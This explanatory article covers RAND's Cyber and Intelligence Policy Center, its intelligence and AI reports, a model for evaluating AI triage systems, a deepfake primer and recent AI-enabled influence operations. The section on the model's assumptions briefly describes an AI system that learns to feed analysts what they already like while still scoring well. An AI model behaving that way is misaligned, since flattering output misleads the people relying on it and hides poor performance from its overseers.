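# The RAND Cyber and Intelligence Policy Center and its work on AI, intelligence and information threats

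## What the center was, who paid for it and what influence can be documented

The RAND Cyber and Intelligence Policy Center was a research unit at RAND, a nonprofit American research organization. It studied intelligence agencies, cyber operations and the protection of secrets, and its known customer was the US Defense Department. Public reports from 2018 to 2021 name the center. They cover social media as a source of intelligence, the vetting of people who hold security clearances, coercion by cyberattack and, in one confirmed case, artificial intelligence (AI). RAND no longer lists the center among its research programs, though other parts of RAND still work on the same subjects.

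### Place in RAND and sources of money

The center was part of RAND's National Security Research Division (NSRD), which does defense and security research. The division also runs the National Defense Research Institute (NDRI). NDRI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), meaning a privately run organization that does research for its sponsoring agencies under a long-term government contract. RAND runs three other FFRDCs, which serve the Air Force, the Army and the Department of Homeland Security, according to its page *About NSRD*. An older RAND page, *National Defense Research Institute*, describes NDRI's purpose as research on complex defense problems that call for objectivity and "an explicit national-interest charter".

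The prefaces to the center's 2018 and 2019 reports place it inside NDRI, while the 2021 preface places it inside NSRD, "which operates" NDRI. This is probably only a change in RAND's wording, but it has some bearing on who paid for the center, because NSRD also takes clients from outside the FFRDC contract.

NDRI's sponsors all belong to the Defense Department: the Office of the Secretary of Defense (the department's civilian headquarters staff), the Navy and Marine Corps, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, and the department's separate agencies and intelligence organizations. RAND lists NSRD's clients outside the FFRDC as the State Department, intelligence agencies outside the Defense Department, allied countries' defense organizations, and philanthropic foundations. The division's home page names the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Commerce Department, the National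 Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Japan and South Korea among recent sponsors and partners.

Those lists cover who *may* commission work from the institute or the division, so the presence of the Navy or the State Department on a list is not evidence that either paid for a given study by the center. A report's sponsor is listed on its title page or in its preface. The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored all three reports described below, but the prefaces do not include the amounts.

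### The earlier name, the directors and the disappearance

The center seems to have grown out of an older NSRD unit, the Intelligence Policy Center. That name was in use by 2008, when RAND credited a technical report to the unit (RAND, 2008). Gregory Treverton, who chaired the US government's National Intelligence Council until January 2017, had earlier directed the unit, according to Just Security's *Gregory F. Treverton*. John Parachini, a RAND policy analyst who works on weapons proliferation, also directed it, according to 38 North's *John Parachini*. Neither biography dates the appointment.

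RAND most likely renamed its Intelligence Policy Center the Cyber and Intelligence Policy Center, and widened its remit to cyber policy, while a 2018 report was in production. The report's preface attributes the research to the Cyber and Intelligence Policy Center, but its acknowledgments credit the leaders of the Intelligence Policy Center. Richard Girven, who had been director of analysis at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, held posts under both names. RAND describes him as associate director of the Intelligence Policy Center and "later director" of the Cyber and Intelligence Policy Center, a title he held by September 2018. The same evidence would fit a merger with another group, and RAND's biography of Girven does not settle which happened.

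The center's end is harder to date. The latest known report under its name is from 2021, based on research completed that March, and the preface still refers readers to a web page and a director. By August 2026 NSRD listed four programs: Acquisition and Technology Policy; International Security and Defense Policy; Navy and Marine Forces; and Personnel, Readiness, and Health. The center is not among them, and RAND's page gives neither a date nor a reason for its absence.

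Some of this may be relabeling. International Security and Defense Policy was also a center in 2018, when RAND (2018) announced Christine Wormuth as its director, and one of the four programs now has that name. No program has a name like Cyber and Intelligence Policy, and the public record does not show where that center's staff and projects went.

RAND has continued to work on the center's subjects since the center ended. *All Publications*, the division's list as of November 2026, includes work on the readiness of US cyber forces, security clearances, the Defense Department's purchase of generative AI for influence activities, and Inverted Rook, a crisis wargame that Girven designed. RAND now also works on AI in its Center for AI, Security, and Technology, which RAND (2026) places in a separate division, Global and Emerging Risks. Nothing connects that center's founding to the loss of this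 one.

### The public reports

Three reports can be assigned to the center from their own prefaces.

- Williams and Blum (2018), in *Defining Second Generation Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) for the Defense Enterprise*, wrote on intelligence drawn from public sources.
- Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats*, wrote on the vetting of people with access to secrets.
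- Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, wrote on AI.

The center's cyber work also includes *Fighting Shadows in the Dark* (2019), a study of coercion in cyberspace led by Quentin Hodgson. He later led *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a RAND study of AI and cyberattacks.

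The open-source report mostly defines its subject. Open-source intelligence once meant government staff translating foreign news into English for analysts elsewhere. Williams and Blum argue that social media changed the work enough to count as a second generation. They date this generation to 2005, when the intelligence community created its Open Source Center and ordinary users were adding more and more material to the web. They divide the material into news media, gray literature, and long and short social media posts, because each type presents different difficulties at each step, from acquiring and validating an item to working out its intelligence value and conveying that value to a client.

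Williams and Blum's advice on software is still useful. Commercial tools for analyzing social media change too fast for any catalog of them to stay current, so they explain the underlying methods, which are the analysis of word use, of networks of contacts, and of location. An agency that understands these methods can judge new products as they appear. To keep the study unclassified, Williams and Blum used only public documents. They concede that these are a small part of what the intelligence community has, and that a fuller study would need extensive data from practitioners.

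Luckey and colleagues studied people who use their legitimate access against their employer, a problem that falls between computer security and personnel policy. Their examples are Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who took and released classified data, and Nidal Hasan, an Army major who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. The government investigates people before it clears them and again at intervals, a process with origins in the Second World War. Continuous evaluation would check largely the same kinds of records in near-real time, so that investigators could concentrate on the people the system flags. Luckey and colleagues suggest that this might even be less invasive for everyone else.

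The team reviewed documents and literature, interviewed experts, and reported ten findings, the first of which was that the government had no shared definition of an insider threat. Federal agencies focused almost entirely on foreign adversaries and counterintelligence, while private firms focused on stolen intellectual property and money. Luckey and colleagues proposed a single definition that covered both sets of concerns and included negligence as well as malice. They asked that it also mention physical violence explicitly. They also found that no statute defined insider threat or continuous evaluation.

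Luckey and colleagues had much less evidence on whether continuous evaluation works. Many government programs were in early phases, and most results were not public. Methods that watch for warning signs in behavior had little or no baseline data, and technical monitoring could not stop insiders on its own. Luckey and colleagues still judged that continuous evaluation could cost less than the existing process in the long run, but they based this on comparisons of estimates and acknowledged that the full direct costs were unknown. This is a reasonable case for trying continuous evaluation and measuring the results, but it does not show that the method catches more insiders.

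Two similar RAND publications from 2018 do not belong on the list. *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* (Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, 2018) lists Girven as an author and identifies him as the center's director, but it credits the analysis to NDRI as a whole. It calls the analysis exploratory because it grew out of a 2017 workshop of RAND colleagues with government experience and involved no new research. *Moving to the Unclassified* (Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues, 2018) examines how intelligence staff could work outside secure buildings, and RAND's page for the study credits no unit.

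An author's name does not reliably indicate which RAND unit produced a report, because NSRD assembles project teams from across the organization. Heather Williams, for example, co-wrote the center's open-source report, and by September 2018 she was an associate program director in RAND's homeland security FFRDC.

The public list is also only a minimum, because it leaves out classified and unpublished work. There is reason to think that people at the center did some work of this kind. Girven's RAND biography mentions a classified game, Chain Reaction, on the supply chains of the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), but it does not identify the unit that ran the game. Nobody outside RAND and its sponsors can estimate how much work is missing from the list, so the few public reports are weak evidence of how busy or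 useful the center was.

### Policy influence

Claims that a research unit influenced policy often combine evidence of very different strength: officials talked to the researchers, someone in government cited their work, the researchers testified or gave briefings, or an agency did what a report recommended because the report recommended it. Only the last is influence in the ordinary sense of the word. For this center's reports, the public evidence shows consultation and citation, but not that an agency acted because of a recommendation.

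Consultation is easy to establish. Ish and colleagues held informal interviews with experts at RAND and in the government, and Luckey and colleagues interviewed experts from areas involved in reforming the clearance process. These interviews made the reports better informed and show that some people in the field were willing to talk, but they do not show that any official agreed to anything.

Citation is also documented at least once, in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal. *Debating Open Source* (Favere, 2024) surveyed proposals there for reforming open-source intelligence. Favere worked for 15 years in the government's open-source organizations and is on the staff of the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. He credits Williams and Blum with "commonsense advice to invest in better tools and tradecraft". He gives more space to *Perspectives and Opportunities*,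 drawing on its argument that agency leaders must press their workforce to change its habits and its complaint that agencies keep public information in a separate silo.

This is respectful treatment from a reader who knows the field, six years after publication, but it is quite limited. The article carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the author's and imply no government endorsement. The RAND study that Favere uses most cannot be attributed to the center. Favere is also unenthusiastic about the public literature in general, most of which, in Favere's account, does not address the questions that practitioners argue over, such as how much curation open-source data needs before colleagues can use it. Nor does Favere seem to have adopted the label that Williams and Blum proposed. The article uses the terms "publicly available information" and "commercially available information", and "second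 generation" appears only in the endnote that gives the report's title.

Parachini has testified before both houses of Congress, according to his 38 North biography. The biography does not link that testimony to any of the center's reports, and he led the unit under its earlier name. There is no public record of testimony or a briefing to officials on the three reports above.

No official document is known in which an agency adopts one of the center's recommendations and credits the center. Adoption would be most plausible in open-source intelligence and personnel vetting, but in both areas a resemblance between advice and policy is weak evidence of influence. The open-source intelligence strategy that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for the whole intelligence community in 2024 could be read as a late response to RAND's advice. Favere mentions the strategy without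 connecting it to RAND, and still writes of the "failure of senior leadership" to resolve the problem. In personnel vetting, the government was already moving toward continuous evaluation before Luckey and colleagues published their report, which takes its definition of the term from an executive order issued two years earlier, in January 2017. Later progress can't be attributed to the report without a document linking the two.

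RAND says that analyses from its FFRDCs account for billions of dollars in savings and avoided costs for the federal government. The figure combines four institutions without a breakdown, so it doesn't show what the center, a small unit inside one of them, contributed.

The lack of evidence that agencies adopted the center's advice does not show that the advice failed. Agencies rarely cite the sources behind their decisions, and advice to an intelligence office may well have influenced only a memo that remains classified. However, the same secrecy would make it hard to tell if everyone had ignored a report.

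### Sponsors and independence

The Office of the Secretary of Defense paid for the center's public reports and had an interest in what they contained. Ish and colleagues record that, before RAND released their 2021 report on AI, both the sponsor and the Pentagon's prepublication review office carried out a security review of the research.

RAND promises several safeguards in the research integrity statement printed in the 2021 report: a demanding quality-assurance process, staff training and project screening to avoid conflicts of interest, disclosure of who funded published research, and open publication. On its page for *Moving to the Unclassified*, RAND also says that all its research reports undergo "rigorous peer review".

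Disclosure is the easiest of these to check, and RAND kept its promise by naming the Office of the Secretary of Defense as the customer in all three confirmed reports. Peer review is harder to judge from outside because the reviews are private. *Perspectives and Opportunities* names two reviewers: Stephen Cambone, a former under secretary of defense for intelligence, and Andrew Liepman, a RAND analyst who had been second in command at the National Counterterrorism Center. Both knew the subject thoroughly, but they were also veterans of the system under study. Such reviewers are better placed to catch factual errors than to question assumptions that everyone in the system shares.

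The safeguards and the sponsor's powers conflict over open publication, because RAND can publish only what clears security review. The review is meant to keep protected information out of print, not to approve conclusions, and no public evidence suggests that a sponsor altered any of the center's findings. However, outside readers cannot confirm that no sponsor did so, or learn whether an unwelcome study was withheld.

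The published reports do contain criticism of their sponsors. Williams and Blum found open sources underused, and Luckey and colleagues found that the government could not agree on what an insider threat was. Sponsors can accept such criticism because it leads to advice on how to do the same job better. They are more likely to influence the research through the choice of question. All three reports are about how defense and intelligence agencies could work more effectively, and none is mainly about whether the agencies should be doing this work at all. Luckey and colleagues, for instance, say that privacy concerns will "have to be explored" but keep to their question of how to vet the workforce. Sponsors do not always control the question this closely. According to Weinbaum and colleagues, the Defense Department funded *Perspectives and Opportunities* but the government did not direct it,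 and they used that freedom to ask which problems the intelligence agencies were neglecting.

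## A mathematical model of AI in intelligence analysis

In the center's one confirmed report on AI, Ish and colleagues tried to work out how an intelligence agency can judge whether an AI system is worth using. Agencies wanted these systems because they had more data than people could examine. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said it would take eight million analysts to examine by hand the commercial satellite imagery he expected over the next 20 years. But an agency on a fixed budget also has to know whether the money would do more good elsewhere, such as in hiring people who know a country's language and culture.

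Besides their informal interviews, Ish and colleagues relied on public documents about AI projects, intelligence practice and ways of measuring machine learning. They collected no data from analysts at work. Their report is therefore an argument that uses some mathematics, and its value depends mostly on whether its assumptions are good.

### Performance and effectiveness

The argument starts from a distinction between performance, or how well a system does its narrowly defined task, and effectiveness, or how much it advances the mission it supports. For a self-driving car's vision system, performance is how often it recognizes a stop sign, while effectiveness depends on how often the car fails to stop at one.

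A company can sometimes connect an AI system's performance to its revenue. Netflix, for example, could estimate how much revenue it gains when better recommendations keep subscribers from leaving. An intelligence agency would have to trace a system's output through an analyst's report and a policymaker's decision to the security of the United States, and then guess what would have happened if the policymaker had chosen differently. In 2016, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described a substitute that included counting how often analysts cited a collection program's reports. Ish and colleagues point out that this measures reader satisfaction, which a program could achieve without making anyone safer.

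They accept a similar compromise themselves. They judge an AI system by how well its output supports the next step in the intelligence cycle, a standard description of intelligence work that runs from planning through collection, processing, analysis and dissemination to evaluation. They use the cycle to derive four functions that an AI system can serve.

| Function | What the system does | Hypothetical example |
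|---|---|---|
| Evaluation support | Judges the quality of reports or their fit with priorities | Sorts reports by national priority and tracks which priorities lack coverage |
| Automated analysis | Changes or adds to data without human supervision | Transcribes, translates and summarizes intercepted communications |
| Information prioritization | Directs an analyst to the items most likely to be useful | Flags reports that resemble ones the analyst rated highly |
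| Collection support | Directs the gathering of new intelligence | Uses intercepted signals to point a camera at a target |

For information prioritization and collection support, Ish and colleagues could trace errors to a measurable loss of time. A bad recommendation wastes an analyst's time, and aiming a camera badly wastes camera time. The return on that time is the share of useful items found or the reporting the camera produces. An agency can reason about the wasted time and the return without settling what intelligence is ultimately worth.

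Errors in the other two functions are harder to separate from that larger question. A faulty evaluation tool might lead an agency to cancel a good program or promote the wrong person, and a faulty summary might mislead a policymaker about the state of the world. Ish and colleagues offer only a partial remedy, which is to grade machine-written reports by the standards that already apply to human analysts, if those standards can be made quantitative enough.

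The cycle only roughly describes how intelligence work is done, as they concede. Gregory Treverton, the former director of the center's predecessor, drew a version in which urgent raw intelligence goes straight to policymakers. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, goes further and proposes replacing the cycle with a real-time exchange in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen together. The method would be harder to apply in an agency that worked this way, because it would be harder to say which step comes next.

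### Why matching human performance is too narrow a test

A simpler rule would be to deploy a system as soon as it does a task as well as the people who do it now. Ish and colleagues accept this as a workable minimum, because the agency's risks would stay roughly the same. However, the rule does not measure how much the agency would gain, and it can be too strict. A system beats people outright only if it does better on both useful and useless items, but one that does slightly worse on one of them may still be the better choice.

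People and machines can also have equal error rates but make different errors. People might often miss vehicles in badly lit images, while machines often miss them in crowded ones. If the badly lit images matter most, equal overall error rates are misleading.

Using AI to check more reports can also produce more mistakes, even if its error rate is no higher than that of human reviewers. Suppose an office has people check a random sample of intelligence reports for objectivity, and authors who score badly face consequences unless they win an appeal. The office then buys an AI system with the same error rate and checks every report. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, going from 1,000 objective reports to 10,000 would raise the number of authors wrongly marked down from 50 to 500, and the appeals staff would have ten times as many of these cases to handle.

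### Measuring a yes-or-no system

The mathematics covers only information prioritization systems that give each item a label of useful or not useful. Engineers usually describe such a system with some of these measures:

- Recall is the share of useful items that the system marks as useful.
- Specificity is the share of useless items that it marks as not useful.
- Precision is the share of items marked useful that are in fact useful.
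- Accuracy is the share of all items that it labels correctly.

Describing the system fully takes two numbers, such as recall and specificity, because its success on useful items can vary independently of its success on useless ones. Any single score therefore depends on a judgment about how much each type of error matters. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which is a poor choice when useful items are rare. If 10 images in 10,000 are useful, a program that labeled every image useless would be 99.9% accurate.

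One remedy is to assign a value to each kind of result and add up the values. This works in advertising, where the price of an ad and the profit on a sale are both in dollars. Ish and colleagues doubt that it works in intelligence. In missile warning, for example, there is no common unit for the disruption to a base's routine from a false alarm and the deaths from a missed attack.

To avoid having to put a value on a missed item, they treat false positives as using up part of a fixed amount of analyst time, and calculate what share of the useful items the analyst will find in that time.

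### Deriving the model

Let u be the share of incoming items that are useful, r the system's recall, s its specificity and c the share of items that the analyst has time to review. (Ish and colleagues use other letters.) The system correctly marks a share r of the useful items and wrongly marks a share 1 − s of the useless ones, so the share of all items that it marks useful is

m = ur + (1 − u)(1 − s).

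The analyst reviews marked items first, in random order. If c is no larger than m, the analyst gets through a fraction c/m of the marked pile. That pile holds a share r of all the useful items, so the share found is

cr/m.

If c is larger than m, the analyst finishes the marked pile, which yields r, and then draws at random from the rest. The remaining useful items, a share 1 − r of the total, are scattered through the unmarked pile, and the analyst reads a fraction (c − m)/(1 − m) of it. The share found is then

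r + (1 − r)(c − m)/(1 − m).

If the analyst reads the marked pile first, a graph of useful items found against items reviewed rises in a steep straight line until that pile runs out, then in a much flatter one. The lines show expected values for a large flow of items and assume that a useful item is more likely than a useless one to be marked. Otherwise, the analyst should read the unmarked pile first.

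Ish and colleagues apply the model to an imaginary imagery analyst who receives 10,000 images a day, of which 10 are useful, and has time to look at 100. By choosing at random, the analyst finds an average of 0.1 useful images a day, or one every ten days. The table compares this with the results of two hypothetical systems from their paper. This report adds System 3 and the figures for 200 images.

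| | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Images marked | Useful images found, 100 reviewed | Useful images found, 200 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | – | – | – | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| System 1 | 62% | 98% | 98% | 206 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| System 2 | 10% | 99% | 99% | 101 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| System 3 (added) | 40% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 54 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

System 2 is more accurate than System 1, but an analyst using it finds a third as much, so an agency that chose by accuracy would buy the wrong system. The agency could also use System 1 to save time, because the analyst could match the old result by looking at 3.3 images a day instead of 100.

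The report also uses System 3 to show that the better system can depend on how much time the analyst has. At 100 images a day, System 3 beats System 1 because it marks a small set of images, a high proportion of them useful. At 200, the analyst runs out of System 3's marked images well before the end and picks the rest at random, while System 1 still supplies good candidates. System 1 becomes the better choice above about 135 images a day, so a change in staffing could change which system is the right one to buy.

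### Setting the threshold

Many classifiers give each item a score and mark the items that score above a threshold. A lower threshold raises recall and lowers specificity. Ish and colleagues show that, under most conditions, the best threshold is the one at which the system marks exactly as many items as the analyst can review. If the system marks more, the analyst reads a random selection from a set that includes more weak candidates. If it marks fewer, the analyst finishes the marked items early and works without the system's help for the remaining time.

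Systems 1 and 3 could be the same classifier set at a loose and a strict threshold, respectively. An analyst with time for 100 images could view the 54 that pass the strict threshold, then 46 of the 152 that pass only the loose one. The analyst would find about 4.7 useful images, more than with either threshold alone. A single threshold set to flag 100 images should do at least as well.

The proof requires that each further loosening of the threshold adds less recall than the one before. Ish and colleagues think this condition will rarely be a serious restriction, because engineers can combine classifiers to fix the places where the condition fails.

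The threshold can have a large effect. Ish and colleagues trained a demonstration classifier and calculated that an analyst who reviewed 40% of the items would find from 40% to nearly 100% of the useful ones, depending on where the threshold was set. With the best settings, reviewing 20% of the items would find roughly 90% of the useful ones, and reviewing twice as many would find nearly all of them. A manager could use a curve like this to decide how many analysts to assign. However, the percentages can't be applied to intelligence data, because the classifier learned from pairs of questions posted on the website Quora and the researchers adjusted the share of positive cases to make the graphs easier to read.

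### How far the assumptions hold

The model treats every useful item as equally useful. But one report may be critical and another only informative, and a system with a recall of 62% might find the routine items and miss the critical one. Someone also has to define "useful", most likely as whatever analysts say they found useful. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023), an article on systems that select and summarize reports for analysts, discusses the biased feedback loops that can follow. A system that learns from an analyst's ratings may learn to supply what that analyst already likes to read, and it would still score very high on measured recall.

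The assumption that analysts without the system choose at random makes AI look better than it should. Ish and colleagues acknowledge that real analysts can tell something about an item from its title or source. If the imagery analyst could already find one useful image a day by considering where and when each was taken, System 1's thirtyfold advantage would fall to threefold and System 2's would disappear, unless the same skill also helped the analyst choose among the marked images.

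Ish and colleagues also assume that nobody attacks the system. This is a large omission for intelligence work, because the people being watched have good reason to learn what the system misses and use that to hide. Even without an attack, an adversary may field a new model of tank that was not in the test images. Ish and colleagues therefore recommend retesting and retuning systems regularly after deployment.

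Measuring recall is also hard, because someone has to know which useful items the system missed. In the imagery example, a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about one useful image, so people would have to label roughly 100,000 to assemble a test set with 100 useful ones. Ish and colleagues warn that small test sets give unreliable scores, but they do not work through this case, where an agency most needs help. Their central result, that an agency can pick the wrong system by relying on accuracy, still holds because one valid counterexample is enough to establish it. But no field data support the model, and the size of any real gain is unknown.

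### What carries over to assistants that write

Ish and colleagues published the report in August 2021, before chatbots that write fluent prose were widely used. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) reported that American and Australian agencies were still cautious about deploying such tools because of the tools' technical limits and a lack of clear legal and policy guidance.

By mid-2026 the CIA was adopting them quickly. In April its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against the agency's standards for sound analysis and sort incoming material, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reported that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before,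 including some in data processing and translation. The agency had also recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) added that Ellis expected the assistants to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

The 2021 categories still help to separate the functions of such an assistant. Ish and colleagues applied them to an imaginary digital assistant that briefed an analyst each morning, and advised judging each piece of its output by how the analyst would use it. When the CIA's assistant sorts material, it is doing information prioritization, and the model applies to that function with few changes. Its checking of drafts against standards is evaluation support, much like the work of the objectivity checker in the example about scale. Its drafting and summarizing are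 automated analysis, for which Ish and colleagues had no model.

The missing model matters because an analyst who reads a summary may never learn what it left out, especially if the original is in a language the analyst cannot read. With recommendations, the analyst can still turn to the unmarked pile after finishing the marked one. A summary can also contain a false statement, which does more harm than wasted reading time if the analyst believes it.

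Ish and colleagues' partial remedy is to grade machine-written reports like human ones, which looks less effective for this kind of software. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), Pfaff, a researcher at National Intelligence University, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Graders could make the same mistake if the standards reward clear structure and confident prose. A better test would check a sample of statements against their sources and count omissions as well as errors. The CIA seems to regard the matter as unsettled. In The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, Ellis is reported as saying that analysts are experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI produces.

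The broader lesson that effectiveness depends on use still applies, and later RAND work supports it. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) studied how the Department of the Air Force combines several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. The study is not confirmed as a center report, though Lance Menthe reviewed a draft of the 2021 report. They recommend teaching analysts to anticipate where an AI system will fail, based on the limits of its training data. They also advise the department to adopt new tools selectively, because analysts are tired of them, and to favor tools that fit existing routines.

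Warren and colleagues also warn that analysts' skills may atrophy as they rely on AI. The 2021 model assumes that an analyst's ability never changes, so a system can only help. If analysts get worse at recognizing useful material themselves, some of the measured gain will reflect their lost skill, which the agency will notice only when the system fails. Warren and colleagues suggest building datasets for analysts to practice on.

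Ish and colleagues' first recommendation was to choose the measure of success before building or buying a system, and they wanted procurement staff trained to understand the measures. The CIA's current pace of acquisition makes this recommendation harder to follow. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) said that acquiring and clearing new technology had often taken three years or more, and that the agency now aimed to finish most acquisitions within six months. He promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He reported nearly 400 acquisitions in six months but gave no measure of whether the new tools had improved the agency's analysis.

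## Literature reviews and expert consultation on AI-enabled disinformation

RAND has published widely on disinformation, false information spread deliberately to influence opinion, but no public report on the subject is known to come from the center. RAND's International Security and Defense Policy Center, another unit of NSRD, studied Russian and Chinese manipulation of social media, according to RAND's *Hostile Social Manipulation by Russia and China* (2019). The same unit produced a 2022 primer on deepfakes by Todd Helmus, a RAND behavioral scientist.

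It is less clear which RAND unit produced the later work. The published summary of RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) names only NSRD. Another RAND report looked at how China might use generative AI. The Washington Times (2023) reported that its funding came from RAND's contracts for the Defense Department's FFRDCs, but that does not identify the unit.

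The center's one visible connection to this work is that Helmus thanks Richard Girven, the center's director in 2018, and two others for "guidance and direction". That is evidence of contact between the units, but the primer's credit line lists the research under a different unit.

### The 2022 deepfake primer

*Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (Helmus, 2022) is a primer for national security officials on deepfakes, which are videos, recordings or images made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the work. Helmus reviewed published research and consulted 12 experts on disinformation. His main example of AI-written text came from GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, so the primer is now mostly useful as a record of what informed people expected at the time.

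He took his list of four harms from a 2020 paper by Christoffer Waldemarsson on election interference:

- **Election manipulation.** A fake video of a candidate doing or saying something scandalous could appear on the eve of a close vote.
- **Social division.** Partisans could use fakes to reinforce what their own side already believes about the other.
- **Lower trust in institutions.** A fake video might show a police officer acting violently, or a judge discussing how to get around the law.
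- **Weaker journalism.** Once people know that any recording could be fake, they may stop believing accurate ones.

The last of these includes the "liar's dividend", a term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron for the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as a fake. This doesn't require a deepfake, and Helmus points out that Donald Trump called the damaging *Access Hollywood* tape fake before deepfakes were much of a concern.

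All four harms were largely forecasts in 2022. Some commentators had been confident that a deepfake would disrupt the 2020 US election, but none did. Deepfake pornography made with women's faces without their consent was the harm that was clearly already occurring. Helmus treats this as a security problem too, because an adversary could use such videos to embarrass or coerce candidates, journalists and intelligence officers.

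Helmus cites a systematic review that found only 21 experimental studies of how deepfakes affect people. In one of the largest studies, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) showed fake evidence to more than 7,000 people, who were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read about it. But the videos had only small effects on people's attitudes and intentions. Another team found that deepfakes were no better than headlines or audio at convincing people of invented scandals, while a third found deepfakes more persuasive than fake articles. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) found that deepfakes more often left viewers uncertain than deceived them, and that this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

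Reviewing the literature was a good way to find out how little was known, and it kept Helmus from repeating the more alarming predictions as fact. The review could not resolve the disagreement between the studies, because that required new experiments. Readers can check little of what the 12 experts contributed, because Helmus does not separate their views from the published research or say where they disagreed.

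He also explained why deepfakes had been rare, relying heavily on a 2020 assessment by Tim Hwang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Cruder methods were often good enough. For example, someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed drunk, and it went viral. A convincing deepfake took far more work. For a well-known series of fake Tom Cruise clips, the makers trained their models for two months on two graphics processors that cost more than $5,795 each and checked the footage frame by frame. They also needed an actor who could imitate Cruise and many hours of real footage, which exists for film stars and politicians but rarely for intelligence officers.

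Detection software is trained on deepfakes already in circulation, so an adversary would want to save a new method for a critical moment. A major operation would also risk exposure and sanctions. Helmus expected most of these obstacles to fade and wrote that people would one day make realistic deepfakes with a smartphone app.

His five recommendations were:

1. Run wargames on how adversaries decide to use deepfakes, look for ways to deter them, and collect intelligence on their preparations.
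2. Invest in detection, including a shared "zoo" of known fakes, and consider restricting access to the best detectors so that adversaries cannot practice against them.
3. Expand media literacy training.
4. Build tools that let journalists and other nonspecialists check suspicious material.
5. Spread the use of provenance technology, which attaches a tamper-evident record to a picture of when, where and how someone took it and what edits followed.

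Helmus's own evidence suggests that the second recommendation is a weak long-term defense. In a Facebook contest, detectors were 82% accurate on a public set of deepfakes but 65% accurate on real-world examples the contestants had not seen. In 2018, researchers reported that faces in deepfakes blinked at an unnatural rate, and deepfake makers corrected the blinking within weeks. Helmus also quotes a RAND colleague, Christian Johnson, on a mathematical limit to how well any detector can distinguish real images from synthetic ones.

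Provenance avoids this race because nobody has to recognize a fake, but it works only if the person filming has turned it on, and most genuine footage will lack it for years. Helmus suggests that media literacy training may eventually have to teach people to distrust video without provenance. This would increase the liar's dividend, since an official caught on an ordinary phone camera could dismiss the footage because it has no provenance record.

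### Cost, reach and persuasion since 2022

The limiting factors Helmus described were mostly about the cost of making a fake. A campaign also has to reach people and change their minds, which cheaper production does not guarantee.

Production has become much easier, as he predicted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes operators who often used AI-generated personas, profile photos and videos of people talking to the camera. They also tried to plant fabricated research papers by fictitious authors on real academic websites. An invented face requires no footage of a real person, so the case doesn't show that a convincing fake of a particular general is equally easy to make. The Council judges that AI is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign influence operations.

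How far AI-enabled disinformation spreads seems to depend on older methods. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian campaign worked in Latin America through a front called the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the center's staff did research in good faith without knowing who employed them, and they appear to have produced much of what it published. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used it to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign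 material with its models. OpenAI still placed the operation in Category 5 on its scale, the first it had disrupted at that level.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that the Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these drew little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI's investigators, false stories in established outlets appeared to have reached more people than campaigns built on fake accounts. The campaigns therefore needed editors' trust, which they could not gain by producing more text.

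This evidence has gaps. Operators have a motive to exaggerate when they report to their superiors, although OpenAI did check some of the claims. The company can see only what passes through its own models, so it would miss the propaganda of an operator who used ChatGPT only for internal reports. A published article, or even an official denial, is a sign that people noticed a story, but it doesn't show that they believed it.

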